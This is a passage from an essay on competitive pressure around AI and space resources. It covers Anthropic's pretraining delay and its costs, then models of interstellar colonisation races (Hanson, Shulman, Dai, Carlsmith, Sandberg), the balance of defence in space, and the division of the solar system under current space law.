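Despite this revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Revenue also doesn't measure influence over how armies use AI. If the Pentagon buys from a supplier that sets no limits, Anthropic loses its say and the limits it wanted don't apply to anyone.

Anthropic's second act of restraint is too recent to appear in its accounts. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against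 misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, modelled the effect of Anthropic waiting six weeks before one training run. Their median estimate was that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. The modelled figure doesn't cover the other two measures or any safety work Anthropic does during the delay.

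Neither number measures what the delay costs Anthropic, but we can estimate a rough upper limit by assuming that it pushes back all the company's future revenue by six weeks. If revenue would otherwise keep growing at 47 percent a quarter, the delay would leave it about 16 percent lower at any given date. If an equally large rival didn't wait, Anthropic's share of their combined revenue would fall from 50 to 46 percent. This is a one-time loss, like that of a country that pauses for five years and then grows as fast as before. The real cost is probably smaller, since the company can keep selling its existing models and continue its research during the delay.

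Repeated delays would be much harder for Anthropic to sustain. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing quickly. Anthropic would also lose more of its lead during a long pause, since six weeks is already nearly half of the 93 days by which Kimi trails the best closed models. If OpenAI and Google also waited, Anthropic would lose less ground to them, and the delay would postpone dangerous AI for longer.

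## Will resources in space be raced for, fought over or divided by agreement?

Less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on Earth, so nearly all resources lie elsewhere, but they are finite. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) puts the number of stars that people could ever reach at about 10²², because the expansion of the universe carries more distant galaxies away faster than any probe could follow. A company that pauses for six weeks can hope to make up the loss later because its market is still growing, but nobody could catch up through growth once there was nothing left to grow into.

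An economy that grew at 3 percent a year would need the energy of all those stars in less than 3,000 years. Some of them are billions of light-years away, so long before then growth has to slow to the pace at which owners can reach new stars, and it ends when there are no more to reach. After that, a party can gain share mainly by taking or buying what others own. If conquest takes too many resources, whoever reached the stars first may keep them for good, and events on Earth will have mattered mostly through their effect on how the stars were divided.

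### A wildfire through the galaxy

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described how competition could go wrong in space. In his model, colonists send a "seed" to an empty star system, build an economy there and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so the first to arrive keeps the system. Colonists want different things, and their colonies inherit these preferences. Those who put everything into the next launch reach the next empty systems before those who stop to enjoy the system they have. After enough generations, only descendants of the fastest remain at the frontier.

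Life there would be harsh, with only one of all the seeds launched from a colony surviving, on average, to found another. If more survived, the colonists could accept more losses in exchange for speed and pull ahead. They would also give up a great deal for tougher seeds, because if one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the risk per light-year would let one in a million survive.

Colonists racing for resources in space have no use for anything that takes too long to exploit. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". His paper doesn't estimate what fraction of resources would be burned, and its model is compatible with losing most of the galaxy or less than a millionth of it. People still often cite the paper as if it proved that racing colonists would burn most resources.

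### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, later a co-author of *AGI and Lock-In*, answered Hanson in 2012 with a story about two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. One, the Eudaimonians, wants to fill the universe with people leading rich, happy lives, while the other, the Locusts, only wants to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were bound to win, there would be little point in trying to prevent waste. But an even split without waste would be half as good as an entirely Eudaimonian universe.

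Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the farthest galaxies and only then start creating happy lives. Until then, they only have to carry the instructions for doing so. A self-replicating probe already needs an AI system, star maps and a huge library of technology, so the extra instructions might add a billionth to its data, and data would be a small part of its mass.

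He suggested that this might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, they would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts and arrive about four days later. Meteorite impacts, exploding stars and uneven distances between stars would make far more difference.

A principal could instruct the probes to obey orders sent out behind the frontier, so the initial instructions don't have to specify what to build. Stars claimed this way are flexible influence in Christiano's sense, since the principal can launch now and decide later what to use the stars for.

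Small speed handicaps also matter only over very long distances. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart. To take a star on the far side of the Eudaimonians' home, a Locust probe has to travel 10 light-years farther than its rival. With a speed advantage of one part in a trillion, it would have to travel 10 trillion light-years to make up the difference, but no probe can get farther than about 15 billion. Without that limit, the Locusts would eventually surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything beyond them.

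But the handicap has to be tiny. If it were one part in a billion, the Locusts would catch up after 10 billion light-years, which is within reach.

Shulman gave two further reasons for optimism. First, computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so the probes needn't slowly mutate into Locusts as living things might. Second, burning a star system for speed is most useful early on, when each new colony can have many descendants. The Eudaimonians might do some of this at first, but would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached.

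Hanson accepted much of this in the comments. He agreed that a group that controlled a large part of the initial frontier could control a large part of whatever was left unburned, if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else. It could use a star system for its own purposes only after the system had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

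*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter by Hanson, discusses colonists who stay behind. A colony that leaves behind a tiny fraction of its resources loses hardly any speed, so competition selects only weakly against doing so. The few settlers it leaves can fill the surrounding region once the frontier has passed, so the region's long-run owners would be the racers who left settlers there. Hanson estimated at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now.

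Shulman's argument is much more reassuring for people with unusual plans for the stars than for people with scruples about the race. Sandberg estimates that over a billion light-years, a probe launched a year late needs a speed advantage of about one part in a billion to catch up. A year's hesitation is therefore about a thousand times as great a disadvantage as Shulman's extra instructions. Slow thinkers can avoid this disadvantage by launching before they finish thinking, but cautious ones may not want to send out billions of self-copying machines that nobody can call back.

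### Two players and a second galaxy

Wei Dai, whose button game showed how a reckless player can win without a fight, thinks that space is closer to a tragedy of the commons than to a contest over a fixed total. In his example, players A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it owns to send out colonists. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

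The first part is what A has left of the first galaxy, and the second is A's share of the new one. This is the contest function with a decisiveness of 1, applied to shares instead of chances of winning.

A should keep burning resources until the last unit burned brings in exactly one unit of the new galaxy. Differentiating with respect to a and setting the result to zero gives

b / (a + b)² = 1

The players are in identical positions, so a = b. The equation becomes 1/(4a) = 1, so each burns a quarter of a galaxy. They split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.25 + 0.5, or 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it, each would have had 1. Neither can avoid this loss by holding back alone, because the other could then take the whole second galaxy with almost no effort.

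The waste depends on how much extra effort helps, which is measured by the decisiveness, m. For m up to 2, each player burns m/4 of a galaxy. At m = 0.1 the players together lose only 2.5 percent of the two galaxies, and at m = 2 they burn everything they started with.

Ryan Greenblatt, who had defended the strategy-stealing assumption against Dai, expected the true figure to be very low. His understanding was that a tiny fraction of resources is enough to send an absurd number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more wouldn't help. He added that he hadn't looked into it seriously. The physics of fast travel gives him some support:

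| Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass turned into energy per kilogram of probe | Delay behind light after a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 86.6% | 1 kg | 155 million years |
| 99.5% | 9 kg | 5 million years |
| 99.995% | 99 kg | 50,000 years |
| 99.99995% | 999 kg | 500 years |

(The table leaves out the expansion of the universe and the fuel needed for braking.) The probe in the second row reaches its target 150 million years sooner than the one in the first. By the last row, there is almost no time left to gain compared with the billion years the journey takes.

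But in a race for one particular star, arriving a day earlier is enough to win. Sandberg points out that if both sides know each other's plans, the richer side can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster and win every one of them. Damage limits this advantage, because a probe near light speed hits a grain of dust with the force of an explosion, and the thin gas between the stars becomes a beam of radiation. Once both sides' probes are travelling as fast as they can survive, the richer side can't use its extra energy to get there first.

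Dai answered that it can still buy more ships, including warships to escort them. Sandberg similarly allows that a side that has reached the speed limit might launch extra probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that one gets through first, and this could use up any amount of resources.

How much of the universe two rivals would waste depends mainly on how far a probe can travel in one trip. If they can launch directly from one galaxy to a hundred others, they lose only 1 percent of the total even if they burn the whole first galaxy. Sandberg's figures make this look possible, since the mass of one solar system, fully converted, could send thousands of tonnes of probes to every reachable star at about 96 percent of light speed. But if probes can reach only the next galaxy, the rivals have to repeat Dai's contest each time. They would burn half of every galaxy to reach the next, and lose nearly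 half of the total.

Dai thought the second case was possible if colonists could turn matter into energy quickly, for instance with small black holes. If they have to wait for stars to shine, the race will be over long before they have used much of the fuel. Another participant in the discussion had once thought Hanson was probably right, but after studying the question put the chance that uncoordinated settlers would squander most of the galaxy at about 30 percent. They expected settlers to reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, too few for Hanson's selection to have much effect, though they were less sure about travel between galaxies. They said that nobody yet has strong arguments either way.

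### Locusts that like burning things

Shulman's Locusts have almost no advantage over the Eudaimonians, but Carlsmith worries about a version that does have one. These locusts arrive in a galaxy and burn it as fast as they can to reach the next one perhaps 1 percent sooner. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do that. Even an AI that wanted paperclips would gladly sign a treaty against it, because burned galaxies can't become paperclips. The locusts have no reason to sign because they want to burn galaxies, and Carlsmith compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a leopard.

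Dai's contest can show how bad this would be. Suppose B is a locust and burns its entire half of the first galaxy. A's best reply is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it only 29 percent of the second. If the contest continues, with B burning everything it holds in the latest galaxy and A looking only one galaxy ahead, A gets 16 percent of the third galaxy, 8 percent of the fourth and 4 percent of the fifth. A could keep up by burning everything too, but then it would have nothing left from any galaxy before the last.

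This again assumes many short hops. If one launch can reach a hundred galaxies, A does best to burn its whole half as well, which uses up half a galaxy and wins it fifty. The outcome also depends on what the locusts value. Some might care about how much territory they finally hold, and they would gain from a deal that gave them a larger share without a race, because they could save their fuel for later. Only locusts that value the burning itself would refuse any deal, and those seem less likely to exist.

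Carlsmith is concerned because ordinary agents could gradually turn into locusts. Anyone who comes to value growth for its own sake may gain a slight advantage, and competition would favour them. He also warns against assuming that a locust world would be worthless. Locusts would probably be highly intelligent, and perhaps conscious, because they would have to build spaceships and keep solving new problems. He suggests that we might feel about such a world roughly as we feel about nature today.

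### Would owners be safe once they arrived?

All of this changes if latecomers can take a star system by force. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 percent, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can easily keep others from taking them. On that estimate, ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average, assuming that all the value is lost if defence lacks the advantage and none is lost otherwise.

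The commenter argued that because distances are huge, an attacker has to use far more resources to send weapons than the owner uses to counter them. Hanson makes the same assumption about conquest, though he allows that long-range weapons might destroy a colony with few resources. In Sandberg's model, an owner who is about to lose can also convert its resources into waste heat, so the invader gains nothing from the attack. That threat is easier to believe than most threats of destruction because the owner would lose the resources anyway, but it wouldn't deter an invader who only wanted them destroyed.

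There are also reasons for doubt. The most efficient structures around a star may be too big to dodge an attack, so owners might have to build less efficient ones. The commenter also thought there was about a 40 percent chance that somebody could cause vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of empty space. Local defences would be useless against it. Carlsmith says people often tell him that defence wins in space, and he finds their confidence surprising. Nobody has fought a war between stars, so the 80 percent is a guess based on physics and intuition.

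Strong defence would protect a peaceful owner, but it would also make the race more important. There would be little point in hurrying if latecomers could easily throw out the first arrivals, but if they never could, the order of arrival would fix shares permanently. A restrained principal would then keep whatever it had reached but be unable to get any more.

### Agreeing before anyone leaves

Rivals could avoid the race by dividing the stars in advance. In Dai's example, an even split would give each side an extra quarter of a galaxy, so both have good reason to agree. But the agreement would be hard to enforce. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list message from March 1998, Hanson told Dai that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of an agreed pace rise roughly exponentially with the size of their lead. Dai suggested that other colonists in the same area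 would have to enforce the agreement.

Hanson thinks a central authority could keep control only for a limited period. While the economy around Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, the authority can send newer, better ships to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once progress slows, colonists with a head start are as well equipped as anyone who might chase them. After enough different colonists are far enough away, no threat or reward from home can affect what they do at the frontier.

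Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion, although he doesn't expect fast travel itself to waste much. If settlers leave under bad rules, nobody can correct them later. The settlers might use up their resources too early, when waiting until the universe is much colder could let them do up to 10³⁰ times more with the same energy. An agreement would therefore have to come before the first serious launches. It could build the rules into the probes, but each side would need a way to inspect the other's probes.

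### Who gets the solar system?

The race for resources in space may be decided within the solar system. Davidson suggests in an essay for Forethought that a leading country could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources, above all its sunlight. In his account, that country would control more than 99.9 percent of the resources anybody could use, and could probably go on to claim most of those beyond the solar system. Other countries might later copy all its technology, but they would have almost no resources left to use it on.

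Davidson leaves open how much of the solar system a leading country could take. If it produced 60 percent of world output, it might get 60 percent of the solar system, which would make its existing share permanent without increasing it, or it might get more than 90 percent. Other countries would have strong reason to resist, because they could foresee the consequences for themselves. He thinks the leader might be able to reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

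The contest function gives some idea of how decisive a contest would have to be to produce the larger figure. With efforts in a ratio of 60 to 40, the leader gets 60 percent if decisiveness is 1 and 90 percent if it is about 5.4. If the richer side always wins, as in Sandberg's race between two fully informed rivals, it gets everything.

When a country starts may matter more than how large it is. Suppose solar collectors in space can build more collectors, doubling every year until they use all the sunlight. A country that starts five years before an equally capable rival will have 32 times as many collectors as the rival by the time all the sunlight is used, or 97 percent of the total. A head start of just over three years is enough for 90 percent. Under these conditions, a country that spends a few years on safety tests could lose nearly all its share without being attacked.

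A large initial share of resources doesn't guarantee victory. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and sends probes straight to a target 200 light-years away, where they arrive after 240 years. The other group's slower probes would take about 360 years to get there directly. But if that group first settles nearby stars and uses their energy for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. The richer group could have done the same, so it loses only because it planned badly.

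Current law has few rules for dividing resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, Russia and China, bars countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body, including by using or occupying it. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. But it leaves everyone free to use space and has no rule for dividing sunlight or asteroids. A country that surrounded the Sun with collectors could argue that it was claiming only the collectors, not the Sun.

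Governments also disagree about whether a company that can't own an asteroid may own what it digs out of one. An American law of 2015 allows this, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and its partners published in 2020, support the same position, but China and Russia haven't signed them. The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead declared the solar system's resources the common heritage of mankind and called for an international system to manage them, but the United States, China and Russia didn't join.

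These rules were written when hardly anyone could reach the resources they cover. The Outer Space Treaty has no court or police force of its own, and any member can leave with a year's notice. If machines in space doubled every month, as in Davidson's example of a company that outgrows the world, a country that started building on the day it gave notice would have about 4,000 times as many machines as it started with by the time its withdrawal took effect.
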